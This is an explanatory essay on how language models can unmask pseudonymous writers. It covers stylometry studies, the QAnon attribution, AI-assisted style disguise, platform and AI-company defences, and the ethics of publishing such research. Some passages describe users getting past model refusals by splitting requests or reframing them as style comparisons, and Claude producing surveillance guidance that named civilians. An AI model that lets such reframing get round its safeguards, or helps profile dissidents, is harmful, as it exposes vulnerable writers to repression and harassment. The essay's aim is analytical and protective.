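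In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported cases that included "surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents". According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a summary by the community site anoni.net, Anthropic found the surveillance operations between January and July, some of which targeted people living abroad. In one domestic case, Claude eventually produced guidance that named ten civilians. The summary doesn't say that any of the ten wrote under a pseudonym.

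*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) analysed those cases for Just Security. According to the anoni.net summary, the three Citizen Lab researchers argue that AI can replace some of the translators, analysts and engineers that digital repression used to require. They also note that exile communities leave a lot of information on social media and organisations' websites, which a model can turn into a report on someone's contacts, politics and location. A model that can do this for a named activist can also do much of the analysis needed to identify an unnamed one. The researchers add that Anthropic's report doesn't show that any of this led to a physical attack.

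### No confirmed case so far

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a government identifying a political writer through a machine's analysis of their text. But governments are interested in the technique. In 2022 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called HIATUS to develop software that attributes texts to authors and software that hides an author's style.

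The absence of a known case is weaker evidence here than it would be for a public activity. A secret court doesn't have to explain how the police found a blogger, and police who got a name from a model could present the phone records they collected afterwards. AI companies can see only what happens on their own services. The strong results are also recent. Anthropic's report says that only one of its misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that case concerned copying a model. The surveillance cases therefore involved weaker systems than the one that did best on the ICML reviews.

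One well-known search failed even though the conditions seemed good. In September 2018 The New York Times published an unsigned essay by a senior official who claimed to be resisting President Trump from inside the administration. Trump wanted the name, there were perhaps a few hundred candidates, and many of them had published speeches or statements. Journalists and amateurs searched the text for clues, and many settled on the word "lodestar", a favourite of Vice President Mike Pence. The author was Miles Taylor, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, who named himself in October 2020. Today's models might do better, but Taylor would still be hard to recognise if he had published little under his own name.

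Authorship analysis has also helped a political writer. In 2013 the computer scientist Patrick Juola described a US immigration case in which an asylum seeker said he had written unsigned articles criticising his home government. The man needed to prove this because being the author put him in danger at home. Juola compared the articles with the man's signed work, and the result supported his claim.

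### Employers, campaigners and harassers

An employer that wants to identify an anonymous critic has no subpoena power, and a lawsuit against an unnamed defendant may have to pass a test like the one in *Dendrite*. Text analysis lets the employer avoid going to court. It also has an unusually good set of candidates to compare, because it knows who works there and holds years of their emails. Even at $4 a person, checking 2,000 employees would cost $8,000, less than many lawsuits cost in their first month.

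The result would probably be a shortlist that includes innocent people, but that may be enough for the employer. Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason. Federal law protects workers who complain together about pay and conditions, but an employee picked out by a program may never learn why they lost their job in the next round of redundancies.

Campaigners and harassers have fewer ways to identify someone than states or companies do. They can't send a legal demand, most can't buy spyware, and they have no staff register to search. Before language models, identifying a careful stranger could take one of them weeks, and few people had the patience or skill. Now an attempt costs a few dollars. Relative to what each had before, this adds more to a private pursuer's power than to a state's, because the state already had several other ways to find a name and the private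 pursuer may have had no practical one.

Private pursuers also tend to have one target, so they don't have to search a million accounts. They often already know something that narrows the pool of candidates, such as the target's city or workplace. Many of them don't much mind being wrong. The crowd that sent angry messages to a Wisconsin school district over a post by someone else risked nothing by making that mistake.

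This supports a rival claim, that the technique spreads power instead of concentrating it. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because power can move from pseudonymous writers to everyone who wants to find them, large and small. A blogger who criticises both a government and an extremist movement would gain nothing if the movement's followers could look for her as cheaply as the police can. Narayanan's remark to Grech would then need updating, because people would also be losing some of the privacy from neighbours and colleagues that the internet gave them.

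Pursuers still differ greatly in what they can do with a name. A ministry can jail the writer, an employer can fire them, and a harasser can publish their address. A citizen who learns which official runs an abusive anonymous account can usually only tell other people.

### Turning the method on the powerful

Citizens can use authorship analysis against people with influence. The best-known example concerns Q, an anonymous person or group who claimed access to US government secrets. Q began posting cryptic messages on the message board 4chan in October 2017 and later posted on 8chan. The posts created the QAnon conspiracy movement, some of whose followers committed violent crimes. Readers had no way to check whether Q was a high official.

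In February 2022 David Kirkpatrick reported in The New York Times that two research teams had separately compared Q's messages with other writers' texts. The Swiss company OrphAnalytics compared how often short sequences of characters appeared in each writer's texts. The French computational linguists Florian Cafiero and Jean-Baptiste Camps trained software on texts by 13 possible authors and then applied it to Q's messages in order. Both teams found that the early messages most resembled the writing of Paul Furber, a South African software developer who was among the first to promote Q, and the later ones that of Ron Watkins, who helped to run 8chan. The change came around the time that Q moved to 8chan.

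Both men denied it. Watkins told the newspaper, "I am not Q." Furber didn't dispute the resemblance but said that Q's messages had influenced his writing. The researchers replied that their samples included tweets Furber wrote in the first days after Q appeared, which left little time for that influence. Furber's explanation is still reasonable to consider, since Kelsey Piper found a similar effect among friends who chat with each other.

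Nobody has confirmed the identification. The candidates came from journalists' earlier reporting, and the real author may not have been among them. The agreement between two different methods makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't rule out that possibility, because both teams compared many of the same suspects. The match between the change of style and the change of website is stronger evidence, because the software had no information about where Q was posting.

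The analysis had modest effects on accountability. It gave readers good reason to doubt that Q was a senior official, which matters when people act on what an anonymous insider tells them. It didn't stop the messages, which resumed in June 2022 after a year and a half. Watkins ran for Congress in Arizona that year and lost heavily in the Republican primary, though his own campaign may explain the loss better than the analysis does.

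The case does show that small teams can examine an influential anonymous writer without the state's help. Similar work could expose officials who praise themselves from fake accounts. But this method works only on power that people exercise through writing. A court that withholds its evidence or a ministry that makes an arrest in secret leaves no pseudonymous text to analyse. That is the main reason individuals can't fully do the same in return, and cheaper models don't change it.

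### The companies that sell the models

The strongest models belong to a few American companies, which can refuse to serve a pursuer. Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to monitor or profile people without their consent, and OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. A government's ability to use the best systems therefore depends partly on decisions by companies in San Francisco. These companies can now obstruct police work by refusing access, which gives them a new kind of influence.

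This obstacle can fail. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in China who gained access through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. They probably belonged to a private technology company working for provincial governments. AI companies can also lose control of systems they helped to build. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* describes a domestic surveillance system, one of Anthropic's cases, that ran entirely on local models, so banning the account that had used Claude to develop it didn't shut it down. The tool in OpenAI's "Peer Review" case apparently ran on a small model from Meta that anyone can download.

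A ban from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models hinders some methods of identification more than others. It greatly hinders recognising an author from memory, because the downloadable DeepSeek model tested by Desai and colleagues named only about a tenth as many ICML reviewers as Claude Fable 5.2. It hinders tracing someone through the facts in their posts much less, since open-weight models with web search were among the best in Wen and Li's test. The two companies' control over access therefore hardly protects a dissident who has published too little for any model to recognise.

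AI companies also learn whom their customers are looking for. Google and Apple already warn users when they detect attacks by state-backed hackers. But the person a Claude user is trying to identify is often not an Anthropic customer, and the company may have no way to contact someone known only by a pseudonym. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages their members read. They also think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, but that outsiders can't judge whether they do without standardised reports. The anoni.net summary reports finding no public response from Anthropic or the other three companies by 8 November.

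## How writers can protect themselves, and how well it works

Disguising one's writing style can defeat programs that count writing habits, and it lowers the chance that a language model will recognise the author from memory. It does little against a search for the person who fits the facts in the posts. To guard against that, writers have to disclose fewer personal facts.

### Disguise by hand

Untrained people could defeat the stylometry of 2012 in about an hour. For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each submitted about 6,500 words of essays, reports or other formal writing as known samples, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, without advice on how. In the other, they read 2,500 words of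 Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, then described their day in its style.

The researchers used three programs to try to identify who wrote each passage from pools of 5 to 40 people. All three did far better than chance on people's ordinary writing. On the disguised passages, two fell to about the level of random guessing, which with 40 candidates means one right answer in 40. The third, which measured 557 features of each text, did somewhat better. The programs attributed the imitations to McCarthy up to 67% of the time. Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and the passages did contain shorter sentences and simpler words.

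Machine translation into another language and back was a much weaker disguise. After translation through German or Japanese, two of the programs named the right author about half the time, down from about 65%, and the third did so about 75% of the time, down from 85%. Translation also ruined some of the text. After going through German and Japanese, a line from *The Road* about how the things you put into your head stay there forever became "You are dead, that there always is set".

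The programs had been trained only on people's ordinary writing, not on disguised text. A pursuer today can train a program on disguised text, or use a language model that analyses meaning. The participants had hidden their style in descriptions of their own neighbourhoods, and a program counting syllables could not use what those descriptions said. A language model might recognise the neighbourhood, as GPT-4 placed an invented Reddit user in Melbourne from a remark about a hook turn.

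### Rewriting by AI

Writers can also use language models to disguise their style. Desai and colleagues told Google's Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite texts from their study so that the author's style was harder to identify but the meaning stayed the same. They then tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon could identify who wrote the rewritten texts. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy after rewriting as a share of its accuracy before.

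| Texts | Model naming the author | Original (% correct) | Rewritten (% correct) | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41 | about 15 | 37% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 62% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0 | 6.9 | 69% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6 | 15.8 | 85% |
| New research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 90% |

Rewriting helped reviewers most and paper authors least, probably because a rewritten paper keeps its topic. Opus 5.5 could name an author about half the time from the title and abstract alone. A review's topic is probably less revealing, because many people could have reviewed the same paper.

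A faithful rewrite can fail to hide a writer's identity, as in the case of the *Nature Sustainability* reviewer whom Claude Fable 5.2 identified. Rewriting the review would remove its British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing, but it would have to keep the specialist point that, according to the model's explanation, had already narrowed the candidates to a few people.

Rewriting gives well-known authors little protection. For 34 stories, Opus 5.5 rated the author as very familiar. It named the author correctly for 32 of the originals and, on average, 27.5 of the rewritten versions. The researchers didn't try Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, but it would probably have named more authors than Opus 5.5 did.

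The models could almost never identify the people behind AI-generated journal reviews, but in many of those reviews the AI may have supplied the opinions as well as the wording. A political writer could hide the same way, but only by using AI to generate the opinions too.

Rewriting works better when the model has a description of the habits to remove. In *I Am No One* (2026), Khan, He and colleagues gave a small open-weight model five samples of a person's writing and had it describe their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote the person's texts to suppress those traits. The researchers tested how well a program could still identify the writers, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. The score fell from 66 to 26 among ten bloggers and from 77 to 21 among nine people who had written Google reviews. Paraphrasing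 without a description of the person's style only lowered the scores to 37 for the bloggers and 29 for the reviewers. When the researchers retrained the program on rewritten reviews, as a determined pursuer might, its score on the reviewers was 35.

Some of this protection comes from losing content. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the F1 score can't show whether rewriting hid the writer's style or damaged the message. In one of their examples, an article on "human stupidity" became one about "human behavior patterns", a change that would weaken satire. With a different model that stayed closer to the original meaning, the score among the bloggers fell only to 49.

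### Hiding a whole archive

Someone who writes under a lasting pseudonym has to disguise hundreds of posts, and a pursuer can use each one as another sample. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit experiment in which a program ranked the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% of the time when given 16.

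Their own method is designed to hide a set of posts together. It summarises each post, generates several new versions from the summary, and then picks one version of each so that the set as a whole looks less like the person's other posts and more like other people's. The researchers tested it on groups of 250 accounts, with a program that tried to match two sets of posts by the same person. With one Reddit post in each set, the right account was among the program's top eight matches 2.9% of the time, which is no better than chance (8 in 250 is 3.2%). With 16 blog posts in each set, it was in the top eight 61% of the time, compared with 84% and 94% when the posts were rewritten with two older tools.

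So even against the best of these methods, the program cut 250 bloggers to a shortlist of eight more than half the time. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the best method gives complete anonymity, since the topics, events and preferences in a post can survive the rewriting. The method also works by choosing versions of many posts together, which comes too late for a ten-year archive that people have already copied.

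Writers who make their posts resemble other people's put those people at risk. Ma and colleagues warn that a pursuer could link the rewritten posts to another user with a similar style, and Brennan and colleagues describe deliberate imitation as a kind of "framing". Where police act on weak matches, the writer's disguise could harm an innocent person.

### Getting advice without giving away the draft

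Some tools tell writers which features of their text could identify them and let them do the rewording. In 2012 Brennan and colleagues announced Anonymouth, which suggests changes based on stylometry. Zhang and Zhang added a similar function to their agent for identifying who wrote a news article. After trying to identify the author, the agent lists identifying features, such as specialist terms or a habitual sentence structure, and recommends changes. The writer can make these by hand or have a model make them.

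In one test, the agent had to pick out one journalist's articles from a set in which half were by other people. Its F1 score was 83 on the original articles, 76 after a plain paraphrase and 56, close to guessing, after a rewrite that followed the agent's advice. In a second test, the agent wasn't given a named suspect. The true author was among its top three suspects for 15.6% of the originals, 3.5% of the paraphrases and 1.2% of the guided rewrites.

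These results probably overstate how well the advice works, because the same agent gave the advice and then tried to identify the author. Someone using a different method could find clues the agent never mentioned. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than current models.

Using a commercial AI service for advice or rewriting creates its own privacy risk. The company receives the original draft, often through an account registered to the writer, and may also hold the disguised version. Anyone who can compel the company to hand over its records can match the published post to the customer. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying of sensitive chats that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that".

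Some services pass people's requests on to AI companies without their names or IP addresses. Pham and colleagues tested whether a company could still recognise its customers from what they typed, by comparing anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known customers. They set the method to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who weren't known customers. It correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 software developers, and for up to about 10% of several hundred or more general chatbot users. Tools that remove names and disguise style barely changed these figures, partly because a single matched conversation is enough to identify someone. This was a simulation by outside researchers, who don't report any AI company doing it.

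Writers can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own computer, as Vitalik Buterin did to disguise his unsigned document. The model Khan and colleagues used for rewriting is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

Dilworth's *Occluded Oculus* (2026) also recommends local tools, and compares several kinds of disguise on a single essay. The most effective was to insert invisible characters, swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets and change some spellings. This mostly confuses software, since a human reader sees almost the same text. Dilworth concedes that a pursuer can undo the character tricks by cleaning the text before analysing it.

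### Saying less

Lermen and colleagues warn that the risk of being identified rises with every detail a person posts. In their test on film fans, people who had discussed more films in both sets of posts were much easier to link.

Leaving out one rare fact can make a writer much harder to identify. Suppose a blogger works for a company with 2,000 employees. One in 20 of them works in the blogger's department, one in 10 joined in the same year, and one in 50 commutes by ferry. If these facts are independent, the blogger is probably the only employee who fits all three. Without the ferry, about ten people fit. The company could then compare the writing style of those ten people's emails with the blog's, so someone who has hidden the rare facts still has a reason to disguise their style.

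Removing the obvious identifiers isn't enough. GPT-4 still worked out the location of more than half of the Reddit users whose comments a commercial tool had cleaned. Adding false details may not help much either, since the Netflix attack still worked when two of the eight ratings were completely wrong. False details could work better against a language model that rules out candidates who contradict the posts, but none of these studies tested that.

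Writers can keep a separate account for each subject. Someone who writes about football under one name and the health ministry under another reveals less through each, as long as nobody links the two accounts. Preventing that can be hard, because the same person's style and interests tend to appear in both. Brennan and colleagues quote Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, who realised after a talk on stylometry that the technique could have embarrassed the organisation. A program would have shown that the same two people were behind all its press releases, document summaries and correspondence, at a time when WikiLeaks was greatly exaggerating its number of volunteers.

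Pseudonymous writers can also protect themselves by not reusing anything published under their own name. Journal reviewers who cited their own work were much easier for Fable 5.2 to identify. A political blogger could be exposed in the same way by linking to an article they had signed or retelling a story they had told at a public event. Favourite arguments are harder to avoid. Buterin's way of explaining mathematics remained recognisable across two languages and a machine translation, so someone well known for writing about one subject may be safe only when writing about another.

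Deleting old posts helps in some ways. A web-searching agent can't open a deleted post unless somebody kept a copy, and a company that trains a new model later may not collect the post.

Deleting a post has no effect on existing models. During training, each of billions of texts slightly changes the model's parameters, and the finished model works without the texts. It has no separate entry for the post that the company could remove. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. A writer whose work a model has already learned well can therefore do very little about it, as Desai and colleagues point out.

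### What platforms and AI companies can do

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast programs can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. If a site let each internet address view 1,000 accounts a day, copying a million accounts from one address would take nearly three years, but someone with 1,000 addresses could do it in a day. Such limits make it harder to search a whole platform for critics, but they barely affect someone pursuing a single blogger, because any reader can save that blogger's posts.

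AI companies can train their models to refuse to name authors. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused most often, but on under 2% of documents. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 (1%) through the API. Anthropic could therefore probably make refusals much more common in the API.

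Refusals by AI models work best against people who ask directly. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 typically rejected an open request to deanonymise an author, but often complied when asked to compare writing styles instead. A refusal might still stop a curious colleague who tries only once.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop a more capable pursuer, because someone using their method never has to ask a model who a person is. The pursuer asks it to summarise some posts, search for similar profiles and rank the results, and a recruiter might make the same requests for ordinary reasons. Li, who identified scientists from Anthropic's published interviews, had already got past safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. An AI company could look for suspicious combinations of requests from one customer, but a pursuer can divide the work among several companies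 or use an open-weight model.

Stricter refusals would also have a cost for writers, who couldn't then ask the strongest models whether a draft gives them away.

### The price of staying hidden

Disguising a writing style usually makes it plainer, which may put off readers who follow a blog for its voice. The tone and film quotations that helped Bei Zhenying recognise her husband as the author of the blog Program Think were probably part of what its followers liked.

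Rewriting by AI can also make a person's own writing look machine-generated. In another part of the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 81% of texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the words. Opponents could easily dismiss a political blog that reads like AI writing as automated propaganda.

Starting again under a new name protects a writer from some of what the old account gave away, but the writer loses the old account's reputation and followers. Announcing the move to bring those followers along links the two accounts.

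Disguise also takes effort and must be consistent. Participants in the 2012 experiment took about an hour to complete the task, including both passages. If disguising a post took half an hour, Program Think's 700 posts would have needed 350 hours of extra work, and one careless post could still have given the author away.

Disguising one's writing style does nothing against the other ways of losing anonymity. In its summons to Reddit, the US government asked for a user's name, phone numbers and IP addresses, which stay the same however the user writes. Spyware can copy a draft before the writer disguises it, and a friend who knows who the writer is can tell someone. Writers whose government can order the platform to hand over its records should deal with those records first. If the pursuer is an employer or a stalker without such powers, the posts themselves may be the best evidence, and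 leaving out personal details and disguising the style can help much more.

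## Whether publishing deanonymisation research helps or harms the people at risk

Writers can only protect themselves against dangers they know about, which is the main reason researchers give for publishing work on machine identification. But police, employers and stalkers can read the same papers.

### The researchers' case

Narayanan told WNYC Studios in 2012 that the risk to dissidents was a big part of why his team studied 100,000 blogs. Several technologies could expose dissidents, he said, "and so we wanted to put this out in the public domain". To measure the risk, his team had to build the kind of program an oppressive government would want. He imagined such a government looking for someone who posted recipes under a real name and politics under a pseudonym. A program that relied on subject matter would not connect the two, which is one reason his team made theirs ignore it.

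Lermen and colleagues make the fullest case for publishing. They accept that their work could inspire stalking, the exposure of activists and the suppression of dissent, and they acknowledge in a blog post about the paper that publishing carries some risk of speeding up misuse. But they argue that any moderately sophisticated person can already do what they did, using models that anyone can buy access to. They expect future models to put such attacks within reach of almost every attacker, so they would rather document the threat while the attacks still take some work. They argue that "not publishing would leave users unaware and unprotected".

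Desai and colleagues needed only one question to a public model, and they argue that, for anonymous posters, delaying publication "would only keep them from knowing they are at risk". Piper, a journalist writing in The Argument, didn't want anonymous posters to disappear, but wrote that "more than anything, I don't want them to be surprised".

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Attackers can already do this, or soon will.
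2. The people at risk will hear the warning.
3. They can act on it.
4. The paper gives attackers little that they didn't have.

### Software flaws have patches

One reader of the blog post by Lermen and colleagues defended publication as responsible disclosure, arguing that if deanonymisation is possible, a well-meaning researcher should do it first. In responsible disclosure, security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish.

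Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing the reasoning used to justify publishing software flaws. They wrote about AI research in general, years before models could name ordinary authors, but their argument fits deanonymisation well. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. AI misuse more often exploits ordinary social life, which is much harder to change. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

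No software patch can change a person's writing habits or remove details they have already posted, such as a mention of a cancelled ferry in 2019. An AI company can change its own model but not the copies of other models that people have downloaded.

A closer parallel, also from Shevlane and Dafoe, is a researcher's 2003 publication of a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. But residents who heard about it at least learned that their locks were weaker than they had thought.

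Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open research, so their conclusion isn't a general case for secrecy.

### What a paper gives an attacker

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. In 2012, a large intelligence agency was above this zone because it could have built a program like Narayanan's itself. Most harassers were below it because they could not have used a paper full of statistics.

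Language models have greatly reduced the skill needed for deanonymisation. Piper discovered that Claude could name her while she was running her routine tests on new models. Li identified scientists about as successfully by typing requests into ordinary chat services as by writing code. An attacker could easily stumble on either method, so the claim that attackers can already do this is strong for simple questions to a chatbot. It is weaker for the four-stage method, which takes engineering. A provincial police force or a mid-sized company could well be able to use that method once it is published but unable to develop it alone.

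The researchers' decisions about what to withhold roughly follow this difference.

| Study | Published | Withheld | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | An outline of the two main steps | Code, detailed prompts, ways round safeguards, the scientists' names | None mentioned |
| Lermen and colleagues | The four stages, the models used, some prompts | The web-searching agent with its prompts and settings, code, datasets, names | ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study |
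| Wen and Li | How they made and tested the fictional interviews | The interviews, the correct names, the names matched to real interviews | Their university's board approved it as exempt |
| Desai and colleagues | The exact prompts | The private reviews and the models' guesses | The University of Maryland's board reviewed the work on the ICML reviews |

Lermen and colleagues write that releasing their code would "needlessly make it trivial" to attack truly anonymous profiles. They also claim that any moderately sophisticated person can already do the same. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if many would-be attackers are less capable than that. Desai and colleagues had less to gain from secrecy, because their method is little more than asking a model who wrote a text.

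The ethics reviews provide less evidence about the effects of publication than they seem to. Under US rules, review boards should not weigh the long-term effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so the American reviews mainly concerned the people whose data the researchers used. Desai and colleagues took care to protect those people. Daumé, who ran the ICML tests, sent the AI companies the text of each peer review without its author's name and did the scoring on his own machines. The best model's answers still contained the right name more than half of the time.

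Withholding details did little to stop other researchers. Li published only an outline of the attack in January 2026. In May, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* reported running it on all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and keeping 53 in which the evidence pointed to one person or a small group. The researchers may have asked Li for details, so this doesn't prove that the outline was enough for a stranger to repeat the attack. But Lermen and colleagues had already attacked the same interviews with a method of their own. Shevlane and Dafoe expected this kind of follow-up, noting that a paper published without code often prompts further work that makes the method easier to use.

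When Lermen and colleagues explain how they tried to limit harm, they point out that somebody had already attacked the Anthropic interviews. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this kind of consideration and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each new paper would look harmless because similar work had already been published.

Researchers also have to publish a success rate if they want their warning to be credible. But a security service that is unsure whether to pay for the technique can learn from the same paper that it works, what it costs and which answers to trust. Desai and colleagues report how reliable Fable 5.2's confidence levels are, and Wen and Li describe the models' own confidence labels as a nearly free way to filter out mistakes. A government with a large register of named accounts could measure all this for itself,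 but published results would save a smaller pursuer a good deal of testing.

Published error rates can also protect people whom a program wrongly names. If police arrest someone because software picked out their writing style, a defence lawyer needs evidence of how often the software is wrong. If only the police have tested it, the lawyer has no independent evidence to cite. Published rates help only in countries where courts listen to such arguments.

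### Who hears the warning

Narayanan's claim that the 2012 result was news is plausible. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* he called it the first work to show that stylometry had serious implications for online anonymity. A radio programme and the technology press covered it within weeks.

The 2026 results spread further. On 24 November, Weinberg (2026) described the findings of Desai and colleagues to philosophers in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, after a tip from a reader who asked to remain anonymous. Five days later, 一水 (2026) reported them on a Chinese news portal in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, and wondered whether people should now think twice before complaining about their boss from a second account. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, covered the study by Lermen and colleagues, quoted co-author Daniel Paleka as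 "very worried", and pointed out the danger to dissidents, journalists and human rights activists in repressive countries.

These outlets reach academics, programmers and security specialists, who are also among the people the models recognise best. Someone who writes about land seizures in a provincial town, in a language with few technology journalists, probably hasn't heard of the research. Desai and colleagues think most people who write anonymously are unaware of the risk. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the studies asked such writers what they knew.

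Many dissidents are more likely to learn about this risk from a security guide or a trainer than from a computer science paper. Some guides cover it. *Stylometry*, a guide for users of the anonymity-focused operating system Whonix, warns that no operating system disguises a user's writing style and that a few thousand words or less may be enough to identify someone. But *Stylometric fingerprinting redux*, a post prompted by the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, found plenty of guides to staying anonymous and few that covered writing style, even though the study of 100,000 blogs had come out ten years earlier.

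A warning can also frighten people who are in little danger. According to the headline of 一水's article, the era of reviewer anonymity is over, but the best model failed to name the author of nearly half of the reviews. Lermen and colleagues conclude that "Pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online", yet Wen and Li's cheap agent later found matches for only 3.4% of Anthropic's interviewees. A writer who takes such claims literally may stop writing, even though no program would have identified them. A government that wants such writers silenced would then benefit without identifying anyone. South Korea's identity checks seem to have silenced people in a similar way, and Lermen and colleagues list this chilling effect among the possible harms of their own paper.

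### What a warning can change

In 2012 Narayanan told listeners that people could protect themselves by disguising their writing style without special training, perhaps by imitating a famous author. Dark Reading quoted his team as saying that the attack was "unlikely to work" on someone who deliberately disguised their style. Today, doing so hides only part of the information a model can use to identify an author. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a survey of defences against authorship analysis, also reported that no existing software was considered suitable for general users. Shevlane and Dafoe had a similar worry about machine-written fake news, that telling people to decide for themselves stops being empowering if they have no good options.

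Publishing deanonymisation research often helps least those with the most to lose, because a warning can't remove posts that others have copied or that a model has already been trained on. The warning is most useful to someone who hasn't started writing and can decide what never to mention. A blogger with a ten-year archive can still use it to prepare, for instance by finding a lawyer, confiding in a relative or leaving the country before publishing something especially dangerous.

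Whether publishing protects people overall depends heavily on how many act on the warning, because a paper that helps attackers can affect everyone they look for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would identify 1,000 of its 10,000 pseudonymous critics over the next few years. A paper reaches one critic in 20, and half of those change how they write, which halves their risk. About 12 of these 250 people escape identification as a result. If the paper also makes the government's search just over 1% more successful, that cancels the benefit. If half of all the critics changed how they write, about 250 would escape, and the search would have to become a third more successful to cancel the benefit.

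This arithmetic favours warning trainers and guide writers in the languages dissidents use, and keeping the most usable parts of a method private. It also favours telling companies, which can sometimes protect all their users at once, though the fix may be partial. When Wen and Li added an instruction not to re-identify anyone, the average success rate of 12 model set-ups fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

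### What changed after publication

There is no publicly confirmed case of a government identifying a political writer this way, so no such case can be attributed to a paper. This is only weak evidence that publication did no harm. There is also no public evidence that the 2012 study led to HIATUS, the US intelligence agencies' authorship programme.

The best-documented protective response by a company was small. Li suggested that Anthropic hide the interviews at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had only edited the dataset's description to make clear that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. This should have been an easy case, since one company controlled the official copy. But most of the risk fell on the interviewees, whereas a software maker that ignores a flaw puts its own customers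 and reputation at risk.

Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing, but they don't mention a reply in their ethics statement. Claude Code often refused requests during their tests, so publication can't have caused the refusals.

The clearest benefit so far is to research on protecting interviews and similar records before release. The May study used its 53 interviews to test whether a model running searches could still identify the real person behind a rewritten transcript. Wen and Li used records of successful attacks to train a small model to find the passages that identified people. In a test on 143 fictional interviews, deleting those passages removed 2.6% of the text and cut the attacks' average success rate from 75% to 35%. The usual practice of masking names and other obvious identifiers cut it only to 62%. Even with the passages deleted,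 the strongest attacker identified more than half of the people.

Wen and Li also plan a controlled service where other researchers can check such results by testing models against the fictional interviews. They are keeping the interviews and the list of correct names private to avoid giving attackers material to practise on.
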